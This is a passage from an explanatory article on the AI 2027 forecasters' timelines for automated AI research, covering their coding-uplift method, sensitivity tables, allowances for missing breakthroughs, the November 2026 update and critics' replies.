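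The group acknowledges that some of its inputs are little better than guesses. Its 90% range for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour ran from about 2 to 201. In August it also admitted that it had become "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as a single number that determines what a model can do.

### Forecasting from the speed of coding

In August, the group added a method that avoids time horizons. It starts with coding uplift, the number of times faster a company's programmers work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecaster subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate:

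months to AC = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Here *u* is the uplift now, *U* is the uplift at AC, and *d* is the doubling time in months. For example, suppose the uplift is now 3 and AC requires 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2 and 16, and going from 2 to 16 takes three doublings. AC is then 12 months away if each doubling takes four months, or 18 months away if each takes six.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. The table starts from August 2026 and changes one of his estimates at a time.

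| Uplift now | Uplift at AC | Doubling time | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | Spring 2029 |

The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model behind the latest answers, was further ahead than the company's long-term trend predicted. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

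If employees always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time is still right but the starting level is wrong. The low estimate of 1.2 is at the top of the range METR measured in its second trial with programmers, though METR thought that range was probably too low. Starting from 1.2 would put AC about a year later.

The third method estimates how AI companies' revenue rises with their models' abilities, and relies on a guess about how high revenue would be when AC arrives. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he chose the settings for all three methods and they share the same forecast of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors might have unconsciously favoured settings that confirmed their existing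 views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

### Where a needed breakthrough would enter

The trends already include the effects of ordinary breakthroughs. METR's time horizons grew partly because companies learned to train models to reason at length, so extending the trend assumes that inventions like that will keep coming at about the recent rate. The forecast goes wrong if the next necessary invention takes much longer than usual.

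Such a delay could enter the model at three points, the most important being the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The group makes this share follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises, and sets the curve's ceiling above 100%, so AI can always do every coding task once there is enough effective compute. The group thinks it is unrealistic to assume that people will always be better at some important coding task. The high ceiling is reasonable in the long run, but it rules out AI getting stuck at 95% until somebody invents continual learning. If AI did 95% of the tasks and people did the rest at their old speed, coding could approach but never exceed a 20-fold uplift, and the company would still need its engineers.

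Research taste might also stop improving with effective compute if good judgement needs a different kind of model. Finally, the group calls the step from AI research to everything else "very rough". A system could excel at AI research and still, like Patel's GPT-6, be unable to learn a video editor's job.

Leaving out such delays makes early dates look too likely. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of SAR by the end of 2027, but there is a 30% chance that SAR first needs an invention as big as the transformer. Alexander's version of Lindy's law gives that invention about an 11% chance of arriving in the 13 months after November 2026. If SAR is still 60% likely to follow in time once the invention arrives, the overall chance falls to 44% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.11 × 0.6). To keep it above 50%, the chance of needing the invention would have to be below about 19%. These figures are invented,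 apart from Alexander's, and AI might speed up the search for the invention. But anyone who says that SAR is likely in 2027 has to be fairly sure that it doesn't need another invention of that size.

An obstacle after SAR would matter less, because automated researchers could work on it. The model's feedback loop covers such an obstacle only if more research can remove it without a long wait for real-world results.

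The forecasters allow for missing pieces mainly by adjusting the model's output by hand. In August, Halstead cut the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland's 90th percentile for AC was October 2070, while Kokotajlo's was April 2030. Their medians were about two years apart, so they disagreed mainly about the chance of a very long delay.

Kokotajlo had given his reasons the previous December. He was unimpressed by most claims about the current paradigm's limits because AI had overcome so many supposed limits in the past ten years. He still thought two limits were plausible: continual learning and data efficiency (learning from few examples). These are very close to what Patel and Sutskever say is missing.

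### The November update

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its study, the group announced that all the authors thought SAR likely in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The group called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a large slowdown.

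They calculated from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a reconstruction of *AI 2027* reached 1.7 in about April 2027, so on this measure the world was about five months ahead of the scenario.

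Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on Epoch AI's capability index | July or December 2027 |
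| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods leave out further acceleration, which would make the dates earlier. But nearly all of them rely on evidence from one company, so they could roughly agree even if that evidence is wrong. The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because that rules out many of the simulations in which AI was improving fastest.

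A more basic difficulty is that at least 96% of the model's simulations missed the speed-up, and selecting the few that happened to match it doesn't fix whatever made the others miss. The authors looked for the cause but could not reach strong conclusions.

The low prior probability is also a reason to doubt the 1.7 figure. If someone trusted the August model completely, and thought METR's evidence was five times as likely with a speed-up of at least 1.7 as with a lower one, they should have raised the probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to only 17%. The evidence would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%. Nobody in the group trusted the model completely, so a larger change was justified. But METR said it would not be surprised if total progress were only 1.3 times the old rate, which would make the dates in the table too early.

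The speed-up had also been far behind the scenario earlier in the year, at 17% of the predicted level in the February assessment. By November, a closely related measure was ahead of schedule. The speed-up may have grown very rapidly, the early estimate may have been too low, or the later one may have been too high. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic cut most of the evidence for AI's share of the acceleration.

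### Criticisms and replies

The earliest detailed criticism came from the blogger titotal, who argued that the models behind *AI 2027* were badly built, especially in their treatment of time horizons that shoot up to infinity. The authors admitted that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model's typical path, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating horizons, and corrected the model, which they later replaced. In 2025 they moved their forecasts to later dates, partly because of titotal's arguments. The criticism was therefore useful, even if the original dates now look closer to the truth than the corrected ones.

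Another objection is that a shortage of chips for experiments will stop an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027* replied that about half of AI's progress since 2020 had come from getting more out of the same chips, so if computing power stopped growing but methods improved ten times as fast, total progress would be five times as fast. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the tenfold speedup, which a shortage of chips might prevent. The December 2025 model handles this better by explicitly including experiments as a limit on progress.

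In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete real research tasks about nine minutes long at Google and, after some adjustments by Naam, 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from METR's test were 41 and 33 times as great, respectively, and those in the original *AI 2027* forecast were more than 100 times as great.

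Some of the gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* had said that its benchmark times might not match real work. A constant gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 27 months if the gap is a factor of 100, which is just under seven doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

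Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by contrast, estimates that time horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's test, and that this gap isn't growing quickly. On tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer than on METR's test. Part of the disagreement may come from which tasks people give to AI. If researchers give a better model vaguer and harder work, its success rate on tasks of a given length will rise less than its ability. Naam's data are still a good reason not to treat a long time horizon as proof that AI can do a researcher's job.

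Lifland and some forecasters with much later dates disagree on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this as a crucial difference between him and the start-up Mechanize. Two people could therefore agree on every benchmark score for 2027 and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

The November forecast relies less on benchmarks of this kind, but its critics dispute the cause of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. They do not establish how much came from AI. METR concluded from private data that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but some other kind of spending could still have been.

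Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the update but not its full size. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility. He also thinks that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot, and the group's own revisions suggest the same. In less than three months, Lifland went from a median of January 2030 for AC to thinking that SAR, a harder milestone, was likely in 2027.
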